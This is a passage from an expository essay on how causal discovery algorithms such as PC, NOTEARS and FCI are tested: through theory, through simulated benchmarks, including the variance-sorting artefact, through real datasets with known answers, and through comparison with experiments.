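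The output can also be correct despite a near-violation somewhere in the graph. PC runs only some of the possible tests, although counting only the partial correlations relevant to PC lowered the shares just slightly. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) constructs a case with an exact violation in which an algorithm still recovers the right class of graphs, because it never runs the one test that would give a misleading result. Some cancellations can be detected. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) explains that acting on a false independence can lead to a graph that no causal structure could have produced, and that a program can check for this and avoid drawing such a graph.

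A more ambitious response is to weaken the assumption and accept fewer answers. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, assume only that when three variables are all connected to one another, any two joined by a strong arrow do not have a very weak conditional correlation. This is enough for uniform consistency if there are no hidden common causes, but the method leaves the direction of more arrows undetermined. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) takes the same approach with a different condition. In its experiments, violations of ordinary faithfulness could be very common, while violations of the weaker condition were rare. A cautious version of PC based on that condition made essentially no false discoveries, while standard PC and two other algorithms made errors.

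Methods that avoid faithfulness have an equivalent problem. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that noise can be non-normal but arbitrarily close to normal. LiNGAM's guarantee then still holds in principle, but there is too little information to use it. Kugler and colleagues found in simulations that a version of LiNGAM got worse as the noise approached the normal distribution. They know of no theory for how much data is needed at a given departure from normality.

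They also say bluntly that pointwise consistency proves little. If you run any procedure for proposing a graph alongside an algorithm already known to be pointwise consistent, and return whichever graph scores better on a standard measure of fit, the combination is pointwise consistent, however bad the added procedure is. Almost any method can therefore acquire the guarantee that SGS offered in 1993, so that guarantee cannot be much of a reason to believe a particular output.

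### What the stated assumptions made possible

Scheines and Spirtes, of SGS, proved the 2003 impossibility theorem with Robins, whose argument Freedman had used, and Wasserman, who co-wrote the 1999 critique with Robins. Proponents and critics could prove a theorem together because they used the same definition of faithfulness and agreed on what followed from it. That definition also let Freedman target one condition with a counterexample, let Uhler and colleagues work out how often that condition nearly fails, and gave later researchers a specific condition to weaken.

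Most of the proofs went against the original claims, and a good part of them came from the SGS group. The two sides still disagreed on the practical question. Robins and colleagues describe the implications of their theorem for observational studies as controversial. They list three ways to proceed: measure as many confounders as possible, calculate how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a result, or keep using search methods that satisfy only the weaker kinds of consistency. They write that the choice of a reasonable prior depends on knowledge of the subject matter, which no theorem about the algorithm can supply.

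## Tests on simulated data

The theorems don't show how often the PC algorithm errs when it has a few thousand observations. Researchers usually answer that question by simulation. They choose a causal graph, generate data from it, give the algorithm only the data, and compare its output with the original graph. Because they chose the graph, they know the right answer, which they almost never do with real-world data.

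### The early results

Spirtes and colleagues generated many of their test graphs at random. They ordered the variables to prevent loops and drew an arrow between each pair with a fixed probability. In the linear tests, each arrow got a random strength between 0.1 and 0.9, and each variable equalled the weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent normal noise. They then counted the connections that the program missed or wrongly added, and did the same for arrowheads on the connections it got right. They compared the output with the pattern that PC would return from unlimited data, so the program was not penalized for leaving open directions that the data cannot determine.

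Their best-known test used ALARM, a network that physicians built to model emergency medicine. It has 37 variables, such as blood pressure and heart rate, and 46 arrows. Herskovits and Cooper had used it in 1990 to simulate records of 20,000 patients. SGS ran PC on two samples of 10,000 from those records and on ten samples of the same size from a linear version of the network. They told the program nothing about the order of the variables.

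| Data | Connections missed | False connections | Arrowheads missed | False arrowheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear version, average of ten samples | 4.1% | 0.06% | 3.5% | 17% |
| Herskovits and Cooper, sample 1 | 4.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 27.1% |
| Herskovits and Cooper, sample 2 | 4.3% | 0.2% | 10.4% | 5.0% |

Each percentage is a share of the possible errors, so missing 4.3 per cent of the connections means missing two out of 46. The rates for false connections look small partly because ALARM has 620 pairs of variables with no arrow between them, so one false connection adds only 0.2 per cent. PC was clearly better at finding connections than at working out their direction.

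Tests on random graphs showed how much PC benefits from a sparse network like ALARM. With 5,000 observations and an average of five connections per variable, PC missed more than 30 per cent of the true connections. On dense graphs with small samples, it missed more than half. PC rarely drew false connections in any of these tests, but even on sparse graphs of ten variables with at least 1,000 observations, it drew about 20 per cent of the possible false arrowheads. SGS admitted in a footnote that they did not know whether their method generated realistic graphs.

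### What the code takes for granted

Freedman called the simulations SGS's most convincing evidence and agreed that the algorithms did very well in them. But he set them aside because the code that generates the data contains the assumptions in dispute. A simulation shows how well an algorithm performs if those assumptions hold, but someone analyzing real data needs to know whether they hold.

The random-graph tests show how many assumptions can be built into simulation code. The code left out hidden common causes, made every effect linear and drew all the noise independently. It also made every arrow strength positive, so two causal paths could never offset each other in a plain correlation. The tests therefore could not have included a case like the smoking example, in which a confounder cancels a real effect.

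SGS had already argued for simulation in 1993. The significance level does not show how far to trust a finished graph, so a user needs to know how likely the program is to return a wrong graph from a sample of a given size if a particular model is true. Simulation can estimate this probability, at least for the models it includes, while proofs about unlimited data cannot.

A simulated test is most useful when the algorithm does badly, because an algorithm that misses 30 per cent of the connections when every assumption holds is unlikely to do better when some assumptions fail. SGS used simulation in this way against rival methods. In large simulated samples with hidden common causes, the standard automatic procedures for choosing regression variables did worse than including every variable and keeping the significant ones. Freedman also distrusted those procedures and had no reason to object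 to that result.

SGS also pointed out that researchers can violate an assumption on purpose and measure how much worse the method performs. This answers part of Freedman's objection, but only for assumptions that somebody has thought of. The most instructive failure of tests on simulated data came from a regularity in the data that hardly anyone had noticed.

### Sorting variables by variance

In 2018 Zheng and colleagues introduced NOTEARS, which became one of the leading causal discovery algorithms. It stores the strength of every possible arrow in a table, W, and repeatedly adjusts them all together to reduce the squared error in predicting each variable from its supposed direct causes. To exclude loops, it requires that tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0, where d is the number of variables and W∘W is W with every entry squared. The left-hand side adds up the strengths of all loops, so it is zero only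 when there are none. This approach, which researchers call continuous optimisation, does not test for independence. GOLEM, introduced in 2020, uses a similar method but scores graphs by their likelihood.

Both algorithms recovered simulated graphs with remarkable accuracy, even when the noise was normal with unequal variances. In that setting the data should not, in general, distinguish between members of an equivalence class. The designers themselves found the results surprising. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced the success to the way researchers generate the data. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.)

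In these simulations each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. Researchers typically drew arrow strengths between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. Two thirds of such strengths exceed 1, and a strength above 1 makes the effect more variable than the cause unless other paths between the two interfere. Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. At a value of 0.5, variance provides no information about the causal order, and at 1, sorting the variables by variance recovers it completely. The average was above 0.94 in their linear simulations, which followed common practice.

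A chain of three variables shows how an algorithm can exploit this. Let X be noise with variance 1, let Y be X plus independent noise with variance 1, and let Z be Y plus independent noise with variance 1, so that the variances of X, Y and Z are 1, 2 and 3. PC would return X — Y — Z, since it cannot distinguish this chain from the reversed chain or the fork. NOTEARS instead compares total squared errors. A variable without causes adds its whole variance to the total, and any other variable adds the variance left after the best prediction from its causes.

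- For the true chain, X contributes 1, Y contributes 1 and Z contributes 1. The total is 3.
- For the fork X ← Y → Z, Y contributes its full variance of 2. Predicting X from Y leaves 1/2, and predicting Z from Y leaves 1. The total is 3.5.
- For the reversed chain, Z contributes 3, Y given Z leaves 2/3, and X given Y leaves 1/2. The total is about 4.17.

The true chain has the smallest error, so the method picks the right graph from its equivalence class. But if someone records X in units half the size, every value of X doubles, its variance becomes 4, and the fork now has the smallest error, although the causes haven't changed. If we standardise the data by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, all the variances equal 1 and the three graphs tie.

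| Graph | Original units | X in units half the size | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chain, X → Y → Z | 3 | 6 | 1.83 |
| Fork, X ← Y → Z | 3.5 | 5 | 1.83 |
| Reversed chain, X ← Y ← Z | 4.17 | 5.67 | 1.83 |

With two variables, if A causes B, squared error favours the right direction exactly when A has the smaller variance. This always holds when the two noise terms have equal variance, so the method has some basis. Peters and Bühlmann proved in 2014 that equal noise variances make the whole graph of a linear model identifiable. But the proof requires data on the scale at which the noise variances are equal, and an investigator choosing between metres and yards, or dollars and yuan, rarely knows that scale. Even shared units do not guarantee that the cause varies less than the effect. For example, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target,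 and although both are measured in centimetres, the player's distance may well vary more.

To find out how much of the benchmark performance came from variance, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude algorithm, sortnregress, which sorts the variables from lowest to highest variance, regresses each one on all those before it, and drops the weak connections. They ran it against NOTEARS, GOLEM, PC and others on random graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with 1,000 observations each. For each output, they counted the wrong arrows and the pairs of variables for which it would mispredict an intervention. On the raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. On standardised data, sortnregress did no better than with the variables in random order, and NOTEARS became far worse. Neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM could then recover the true graph or even its equivalence class. Rescaling does not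 affect PC, because its independence tests do not depend on scale.

Nonlinear simulations had the same weakness. On one set of random graphs, drawing an arrow from each variable to every variable with a higher variance led to 7.7 mispredicted interventions on average, compared with 27.9 when the variables were ordered at random. Reisach and colleagues conjecture that variance steers the optimisation so strongly because the first few adjustments largely decide which arrows survive, but they have not proved it.

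Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, independently reported that NOTEARS does worse on standardised data, and illustrated the problem with an example of only a few variables. On their account, the algorithm looks for a simple graph that leaves little variance unexplained, which need not be the causal one. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, showed that someone can control which graph NOTEARS returns by changing the variances, even with access to only some of the variables.

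None of this required bad faith. The NOTEARS paper used a standard objective, squared error, and tested the method on data generated in the standard way. But the benchmark contained an assumption that its users had not listed, whereas SGS had listed the assumptions Freedman objected to. For about three years, users of the benchmark could read high scores as evidence of causal discovery.

### What standardising leaves behind

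To fix this, many researchers began to standardise simulated data before running any algorithm on it, but the 2021 paper had already warned that this would not be enough. In the three-variable chain, the correlation is 0.71 between X and Y and 0.82 between Y and Z. Standardising does not change correlations, so someone who knows how the data arose can still guess that the chain runs in the direction of increasing correlation.

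Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general method in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*. They sort variables by R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables explains. R² does not depend on units. In the chain of three it is 0.5 for X, 0.75 for Y and 0.67 for Z, so sorting by R² puts X first but swaps Y and Z. The pattern is clearer in longer chains. If we extend the chain to ten variables in the same way, R² climbs from 0.5 for the first to 0.94 for the ninth, and only the last, at 0.90, is out of place.

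Accumulating variance is again the cause. The noise added at each step stays about the same size while the inherited variance grows, so later variables become increasingly predictable. The paper proves that R² approaches 1 at the end of a long chain if the average logarithm of the absolute arrow strengths is above zero, a condition met by strengths drawn evenly between 0.5 and 2. Once the variables are standardised, almost no noise remains at the end of such a chain, and few people would have chosen that as a realistic model.

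The researchers tested the idea on 1,000 random models with 20 variables each, using standardised data. Half of the models had scale-free graphs, in which a few variables have many connections. On those, sorting the variables by R² and then regressing beat PC and a well-known score-based algorithm, FGES, except where R² revealed least about the order. On the other graphs, it beat PC and matched or exceeded FGES only where R² revealed the order almost completely. The paper recommends that every benchmark report this simple method's score beside the others, to show how much of the task a shortcut can solve. It is still not known whether R² rises along the causal order in real systems.

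### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Later proposals changed how the data are generated. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes standardising each variable before the program uses it to compute that variable's effects. In the chain of three, the program would divide Y by √2 before using it to compute Z. Both correlations would then be 0.71, and the chain would look the same from either end. But *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, 2025) reports that in denser graphs this procedure creates the opposite pattern, with R² falling along the causal order, and proposes another generator to avoid both problems.

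These repairs concern the numbers attached to the arrows. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) finds that the structure of the random graphs also reveals the causal order. It defines a variable's relatives as the variable itself, all its direct and indirect causes, and everything that any of these affects. An effect has all the relatives of its cause and may have more. In the collider X → Y ← Z, for example, X and Z have two relatives each and Y has three. With enough data, a variable's relatives are the variables it correlates with, so they can be counted and the variables sorted by that count. This works very well on random graphs with roughly one to five arrows per variable, a range that covers many published tests. Changing the arrow strengths or the noise does not affect it.

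This pattern is less of an artefact than the growth of variance, because it does not depend on units and PC uses the same information in its first round of tests. But it does mean that researchers have been testing their algorithms on unusually easy graphs. If the number of relatives rises at every step of the causal order, independences settle the direction of every arrow, so the equivalence class contains a single graph. In graphs that people have drawn up for real systems, the agreement between causal order and number of relatives ranges from 0.5, no better than chance, to 0.96. ALARM scores 0.86, so its structure helps an algorithm considerably with direction, and SGS's results on it may be weak evidence about graphs that lack this feature.

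A newer difficulty comes from causal discovery foundation models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of simulated data sets to propose a graph for a new one. If a benchmark uses the same kind of generator as the training data, a high score may reflect familiarity with the generator. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with 1,200 simulated systems, of which 1,000 come from random graphs, 100 are based on real-world processes and 100 are built on scientific formulas. No method performed best throughout, and strong results on the random systems did not reliably carry over to the others or to real data. The team has published half of the systems and kept the rest for later tests, since any public benchmark can end up in training data.

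Reporting has improved too, though unevenly. *TabCausal* (2026), which introduces one of these pretrained models, gives the score of a baseline that puts the variables in random order and regresses each on its predecessors. It also acknowledges that a specialised method can still beat its model when the generator closely matches that method's assumptions. However, an algorithm can beat the random-order baseline by a wide margin using only variance or R². The lesson about units has also reached applied research. *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks* (2026) standardises its financial variables because NOTEARS tends to point arrows from low-variance variables to high-variance ones, and then relies mainly on a version of NOTEARS for time series. Standardising prevents the choice of units from determining the arrows, but it also means that high benchmark scores on raw data don't show how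 well the method will do.

*Composable Causality* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing causal discovery on time series, argues that simulation is necessary because no observational dataset comes with its true graph. But it describes simulated results as "diagnostic rather than confirmatory" and calls for tests on real data as well. Freedman said something close to this in 1997, and now people who build the benchmarks are saying it too. The paper adds that a generator tends to resemble the models in fashion when it was written. To measure how much this matters, the team also ran its tests on a generator that other people had written independently.

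## Tests on real data with a known answer

A known case is a problem whose answer has been established independently of the method being tested. Testing on known cases avoids the main weakness of simulation, because the data were not generated from the method's own assumptions.

Such a test can still make the algorithm look better than it is, in three ways. Its developers usually choose the case. They often give the program information it could not have learned from the data, such as which variables came first in time, and this information may account for much of the program's success. They may also report only the part of the output that looks plausible. The best-documented examples come from SGS's 1993 book, because Freedman reran two of its analyses.

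### The Armed Forces Qualification Test

The United States armed forces calculate a recruit's qualification score by combining scores on several shorter tests. SGS had the total and scores on seven subtests for 6,224 people, and had to work out which of the seven count towards the total. The official formula gives the answer. The causal relation is arithmetic, since a higher score on a component raises the total, but changing the total on paper does not change the components.

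Spirtes and colleagues gave PC the constraint that the total causes none of the other variables. PC then connected the total to arithmetical reasoning, numerical operations and word knowledge, the three correct subtests. According to the book, multiple regression fails here because it gives all seven subtests significant coefficients. A footnote adds that someone had mistakenly told Spirtes and colleagues that all seven were components, and that they first discovered the error through one of their algorithms. This is the most impressive feature of the case, because they could not have steered the program towards an answer they did not expect.

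Freedman ran the regression and got a different result from the book's. In the table, t is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Subtest | In the total? | Coefficient | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word knowledge | yes | 1.17 | 40.5 |
| Arithmetical reasoning | yes | 1.03 | 36.4 |
| Numerical operations | yes | 0.24 | 10.8 |
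| Mechanical comprehension | no | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| Electronics information | no | −0.03 | −1.3 |
| General science | no | −0.13 | −4.6 |
| Mathematical knowledge | no | −0.24 | −8.7 |

Two of the seven coefficients are indistinguishable from zero. Two more are negative and can be ruled out because test designers avoid subtests on which a good score would lower the total, which leaves the correct three. Freedman's method also uses prior knowledge, since significance alone would have selected five subtests. But SGS had presented the example as one where their algorithm succeeds and regression fails, and it doesn't support that claim.

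Freedman also reports that if the user does not tell PC that the total has no effects, the program makes the total the cause of the three subtests. PC had worked out from the data which variables to connect, but the user had supplied the direction. Nobody would dispute this hint. But in the study of foreign investment and dictatorship, the investigators disagreed about the direction of causation, so a hint of this kind would have settled the question in advance.

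Even with the hint, the full graph was strange. Numerical operations appeared as a cause of other subtests, and four arrows formed a loop from mechanical comprehension to arithmetical reasoning to word knowledge to general science and back to mechanical comprehension. PC assumes that there are no loops. The 1993 book acknowledges that the program can return an impossible graph when one of its assumptions fails, and argues that this is not necessarily a defect. That is reasonable, since an impossible graph is a useful warning. At least one assumption probably failed here, because scores on different subtests share causes, such as schooling, that the data did not include. But the book's account of this example gave only the three correct connections, so readers could not see the loop.

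Freedman also proved that the data alone could not settle the question. Until 1989 the official formula was

total = 0.5 × numerical operations + arithmetical reasoning + word knowledge + paragraph comprehension,

where paragraph comprehension was a subtest missing from the SGS data. Write N, A, W and C for the four subtests, and let U be a small random variable independent of them all. Freedman's rival theory says that the total is the sum of three unmeasured quantities:

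T1 = 0.25(A + N) + 0.5C + U,
T2 = 0.25(W + N) + 0.5C + U,
T3 = 0.75(A + W) − 2U.

When we add them, U cancels and the sum is 0.5N + A + W + C, as before. The two theories therefore make identical predictions about all the measured scores, yet three of the seven subtests are components in the first theory and none are in the second. The rival theory is contrived, and Freedman grants that neither theory fits the SGS framework, because the total is an exact sum with no error term. He also grants that both PC and regression "made the right guess" about the real test, but he argues that it was a guess, which succeeded because the armed forces happen to use a simple formula.

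Freedman also considered the case unusually easy. The components combine linearly by definition, and the way psychologists construct such tests makes the scores roughly normal. Most studies in social science have neither advantage. The method could be tested again on newer scores. In 1989 the armed forces replaced numerical operations with mathematical knowledge in the formula, so a reliable method should select a different set of subtests from scores after the change.

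### Education and age at first birth

In another of the book's examples, the supposedly known answer was a causal model. In 1980 the sociologists Rindfuss, Bumpass and St. John studied 1,766 American women aged 35 to 44 who had married and had at least one child. They wanted to know whether women have children later because they spend longer in education, or leave education because they have children. They found that education affects age at first birth, and that age at first birth has at most a trivial effect on education.

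SGS gave PC the covariances among these two variables and nine others, including race, religion, region of upbringing, father's occupation and whether the woman smoked before the age of 16. They also specified that education and age at first birth do not cause any of the other nine. PC's graph matched the sociologists' view that education affects age at first birth and not the reverse.

This agreement is much weaker evidence than a match with an official formula. To use their method, the sociologists had to assume that a father's occupation has no direct effect on his daughter's age at first birth, and that a miscarriage before the first birth has no direct effect on her education. Freedman points out that other researchers had got quite different results using other variables, and that Rindfuss and colleagues themselves acknowledged how much depends on such assumptions.

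The book stated that its diagram left out the connections among the nine background variables. To see them, Freedman ran TETRAD on the sociologists' original figures. In the output, race and religion caused the region where a woman grew up. The corresponding equation makes little sense even as statistics, because region is coded 1 for the South and 0 for anywhere else, but the equation sets it equal to a weighted sum of race and religion plus normal noise, which can take any value. Race and religion explained only 16 per cent of the variance in region.

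He also found that SGS had reversed some of the signs when they entered the data. In a regression on their figures, women who had smoked before 16 had their first child 2.14 years later than otherwise similar women, but on the correct figures they had it 0.89 years earlier. After the correction, growing up in a broken home was still associated with a later first birth, which Freedman found equally paradoxical. The result would be unsurprising if the variable meant the presence of two adults in the childhood home, as SGS had defined it. But in their own data the variable is associated with less education and fathers in lower-status jobs, which suggests that Freedman's definition is right.

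So PC gave the expected answer to the main question from data that were partly wrong. This can happen because the algorithm mostly depends on whether correlations are zero, and reversing the sign of a correlation does not make it zero. A match with the expected answer was therefore a poor check on the data. The signs of the coefficients would have been a better check, but the book did not comment on them.

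The errors did affect other parts of the graph. When Freedman ran the program on the SGS figures, the resulting graph showed growing up on a farm causing region of residence and smoking before 16 causing a broken home. The second arrow also depended on the hints. Freedman had given the program only the prior information stated in the book. He reports that SGS had given it more, including that smoking could not cause any of the earlier background variables, which would have ruled the arrow out. This makes the arrow an unfair criticism of what SGS obtained, and it also means that the book understated how much prior information they had given the program.

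### How much the hints can contribute

Another example in the 1993 book relied heavily on such information. The sociologists Blau and Duncan had used a sample of 20,700 men to study how family background, education and first job affect later occupation. PC connected every pair of their five variables except one. With so few missing connections, it could not infer any directions from the data, so every arrowhead came from the time order that SGS supplied. SGS said this plainly and stressed that the connections themselves came from the data alone.

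SGS drew a bolder conclusion from Rodgers and Maranto's study of how ability, graduate training and other factors affect researchers' publications and citations. Rodgers and Maranto had combined the arrows proposed by six earlier theories, added two more, and then dropped those that were not statistically significant. With the time order of the variables as its only background knowledge, PC found all but one of the arrows in Rodgers and Maranto's final model. SGS concluded that finding the essentials of the model required no social theory beyond common sense.

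That may be true, but it does not show that the model is correct. Rodgers and Maranto had used the same correlations to decide which arrows to keep, so the similar results came from two searches of one data set. If an unmeasured common cause biased one search, it could easily have biased the other, so a test on a known case needs an answer from some other source.

### The published replies

Humphreys and Freedman objected in *The Grand Leap* (2012), a review first published in 1996, that the algorithms purport to discover causes without specific knowledge of the subject and have no real successes. SGS answered them in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search* (1997). Scheines also replied separately to Freedman. In the abstract listed by PhilArchive, he says the algorithms take data and "optional background knowledge" and return a class of causal models,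 and that they are proved correct under clearly stated assumptions.

This is a fair answer to the complaint about hints. The programs were designed to accept prior knowledge, and an investigator who knows that a total cannot cause its parts should supply that fact. But to judge a program's success on a case with a known answer, a reader still needs to know what information the program was given and what its output is without that information.

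The appeal to proofs is a weaker answer to the strange arrows. If the theorem is true and the output is wrong, either an assumption failed or the independence tests gave wrong results on this sample. Either problem could affect the plausible arrows too. PC uses the same tests throughout, and wrongly deleting a connection can change which tests it runs later. The 1993 book itself describes how one mistaken deletion can cause errors elsewhere in the graph. An investigator who finds that race and religion cause region of residence therefore has a reason to doubt the arrow from education to age at first birth, and cannot simply leave the background variables out of the graph.

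### Fuel economy as a cause of weight

SGS's group later published some failures of PC. In their survey of automated search, Spirtes and colleagues applied PC to a standard data set on 398 cars. In its output, a car's fuel economy causes its weight and horsepower, and its acceleration causes its weight, horsepower and engine size. They call these results "clearly false".

They reported the failure alongside a newer algorithm, kPC, which does not assume that effects are linear or that noise is normal. It first runs PC with independence tests that can detect curved relationships. If the direction of a connection is still unknown, kPC may be able to infer it from the same asymmetry in the errors that LiNGAM uses, but with fitted curves instead of straight lines. On the car data, kPC found that engine size affects horsepower, which affects acceleration, and that weight and horsepower affect fuel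 economy.

Anyone who knows about cars can see that kPC's graph is clearly better than PC's, but it is harder to say why PC failed. Curved relationships may have caused errors in its tests. The analysis also left out the cars' model year and country of origin, and each could plausibly affect both weight and fuel economy. If either did, the data violated PC's assumption that there are no unmeasured common causes. kPC relies on the same assumption, so its better graph does not show that the assumption holds.

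The survey's second comparison used records of 517 forest fires in Portugal. PC found that the area burned had no connection with any other variable, while kPC found that every other variable was a cause of it. Spirtes and colleagues consider kPC's answer sensible because experts had chosen those variables as predictors of the area burned. This is a weak test, because a program that drew an arrow to the burned area from every other variable, whatever the data, would also have passed. A useful set of known cases has to include variables that have no effect, as the qualification test did with its four irrelevant subtests.

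### Cases where the right answer is "no effect"

A test made up only of irrelevant variables has the opposite weakness, because an algorithm can pass by failing to detect anything. SGS examined this problem themselves, using a textbook experiment in which researchers gave 19 rats a drug in proportion to their body weight. The researchers expected that the share of the dose found in the liver would not depend on body weight, liver weight or dose. Regression seemed to contradict them. Body weight and dose were almost perfectly correlated, and regression gave them large, significant coefficients with opposite signs, −3.9 for body weight and 4.0 for dose. PC found no connection between the liver's share of the dose and any of the three variables, as expected.

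SGS then tested how often PC would give the same answer if that answer were wrong. They added a direct effect of body weight to the model, estimated its size from the data, and simulated new samples. Even with 1,000 rats, PC missed the effect in 55 per cent of trials. When they simulated data from the regression model, PC never missed all of the model's effects with 1,000 rats, but it often missed them all with small samples. PC's correct answer on 19 rats is therefore weak evidence that it can detect the absence of an effect. It was good practice to report these simulations alongside the success, and developers could do the same for any case with a known answer.

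A harder test would use data with a strong association but no causal effect behind it, such as data from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. In 1980 its research group reported that, among men given a placebo, about 15 per cent of those who took at least 80 per cent of their capsules died within five years, compared with about 28 per cent of those who took fewer. Taking a placebo regularly could hardly have halved the death rate. The men who did so presumably differed in other ways, such as being healthier to begin with or looking after themselves better.

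The research group adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial, and most of the gap remained. In 2016 the epidemiologists Murray and Hernán reanalysed the data with modern methods that also use measurements taken during the trial, and the gap fell to about 2.5 percentage points, which is statistically compatible with zero.

This case avoids some weaknesses of the earlier ones. The answer is known from pharmacology, and the association is large, so a program cannot pass merely because its tests are too weak to detect it. The case also shows how a harmless hint can lead to a false conclusion. If PC cannot find measured variables that separate capsule-taking from death, it will keep the line between them. Once the user adds that capsule-taking came first, the line becomes an arrow, and the graph implies that placebos save lives. FCI can avoid this conclusion by allowing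 for a hidden common cause.

### Language models and memorised answers

PC treats variables such as "smoked before 16" and "broken home" only as columns of numbers, so it cannot detect an absurd causal arrow between them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have by contrast learned from enormous amounts of text and can judge a causal direction from the variables' names without seeing any data.

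In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested language models on benchmarks including the Tübingen collection, about 100 pairs of real variables whose causal direction is known, such as altitude and temperature. Researchers had assembled the collection to test algorithms that infer causal direction from measurements. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was given only the variables' names and chose the right direction 97 per cent of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method.

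In the same study, the researchers tested whether GPT-4 had seen the benchmark before by showing it part of a row from the collection's published table and asking it to fill in the rest. It reproduced about 60 per cent of the missing entries, so the table must have been in its training text. The 97 per cent therefore cannot be taken as a measure of how well the model would do on unfamiliar pairs, although it may still have worked out its answers to the causal questions rather than recalled them.

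Zečević, Willig and colleagues made a more general objection in *Causal Parrots* (2023). They argued that a model can repeat correct causal claims without inferring any of them from evidence about the world. Text already states many causal facts, such as that altitude affects temperature, and the model can learn the correlations among those statements.

The objection matters a great deal for discovery, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know whether altitude affects temperature, because a remembered fact is as useful to them as a rediscovered one. The answers to known cases have usually been written down. This was harmless when testing PC, which had not been trained on any text, but a language model's training data may include the answer to every well-known case. Its success on those cases is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on questions that nobody has answered.

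One way to avoid the problem is to remove the variables' names. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin, Liu and colleagues labelled the variables with letters, listed which were correlated or conditionally independent, and asked whether a causal claim followed. PC uses this kind of reasoning to orient arrows. The 17 models they tested did little better than chance. Further training on such problems raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. Models have become much better at formal reasoning since 2023, so the scores are out of date. Renaming the variables is still a useful check, because it should not affect a model that has learned the method.

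Another approach is to use answers too recent for the model to have read. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues did this in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025), taking causal graphs from scientific papers published after the models' training data ended. The models were almost perfect on older, widely used benchmark graphs and far worse on the new ones. The researchers also gave the models' judgements to PC as prior knowledge, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. The language model provides the kind of hint that SGS once entered by hand. To find out how much the data contributed, an assessor would have to run PC again without the hints, as Freedman did with the qualification test.

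## Predictions compared with experiments

The most direct test of a causal graph is to change one of its variables and see what happens. Both sides of the dispute had reason to accept this test, because Freedman's criticism centred on the difference between selecting and intervening, and SGS designed their methods to predict the effects of interventions. *A Tutorial On Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2009) calls planned or randomised experiments the usual "gold standard" of causal discovery. *Discussion of Anne's OCIS Talk* (Didelez, 2025) calls carrying out the intervention the "ultimate validation" of a causal claim, but adds that this is usually impossible and that checking a whole graph would mean intervening on many of its variables.

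It also matters whether the investigators knew the result when they made the prediction. Even an honest investigator who knows how an experiment came out can choose the significance level or the reading of the graph that agrees with it. A prediction made before the experiment can be publicly shown to be wrong. Many of the larger tests compromise by hiding the results of completed experiments from the algorithm and then comparing them with its output. This stops the algorithm from copying the answer, although its designers may still adjust it until it scores well. Whether predictions come before results will matter in the same way when developers use production models to test training methods found by AI agents.

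### Grass in a salt marsh

In their survey of automated search, Spirtes and colleagues describe two cases in which they think an experiment gave their algorithms some support. The first concerns Spartina, a salt-marsh grass. For a dissertation completed in 1979, the biologist Linthurst took five samples of grass and soil from each of nine sites in the Cape Fear estuary in North Carolina. Linthurst measured 14 properties of each of the 45 samples, including acidity (pH), salinity and mineral concentrations, to find out which most influence how much grass grows.

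A regression textbook by Rawlings later used these data as its main example, and its methods gave conflicting answers. Regression on all 14 properties selected potassium and copper. Two stepwise procedures selected pH, magnesium, calcium and copper. Regressions on one property at a time selected pH, buffer acidity, calcium, zinc and ammonium.

PC connected the mass of grass only to pH. Every other property except magnesium was either uncorrelated with the mass or became uncorrelated with it given pH. PC gave the same result at significance levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, also found only this connection. Spirtes and colleagues argue that a hidden common cause of pH and growth is unlikely because it would make pH a collider. Other properties that influence pH would then be correlated with growth given pH, and the tests found no such correlation.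 But with only 45 samples, a test at the 0.05 level misses a partial correlation below about 0.3 more often than not, and a test at the 0.2 level does the same for one below about 0.2.

Linthurst's dissertation also describes a greenhouse experiment. Plants from a creek bank received a nutrient solution at one of three pH levels (4, 6 and 8), one of four salinities (15, 25, 35 and 45 parts per thousand) and one of two levels of aeration. Linthurst repeated each of the 24 combinations in four blocks. Growth varied with pH at every salinity, as one would expect from PC's graph. Salinity made little difference at pH 4 and pH 8, which also fits the graph, but growth did vary with salinity at pH 6, which does not.

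The agreement breaks down at pH 6 because the field data included almost no samples from such soil. Nearly all the samples had a pH below 5 or above 7. Only four were within half a unit of 6, and none lay between 5.6 and 7.1. Salinity in the field ranged only from 24 to 38. Linthurst suggested that extreme pH damages the roots, in which case salinity might make little further difference to the plant. PC could therefore be right about the conditions in the sample and wrong about neutral soil, and its graph would look the same in either case. Spirtes and colleagues point out this limit themselves.

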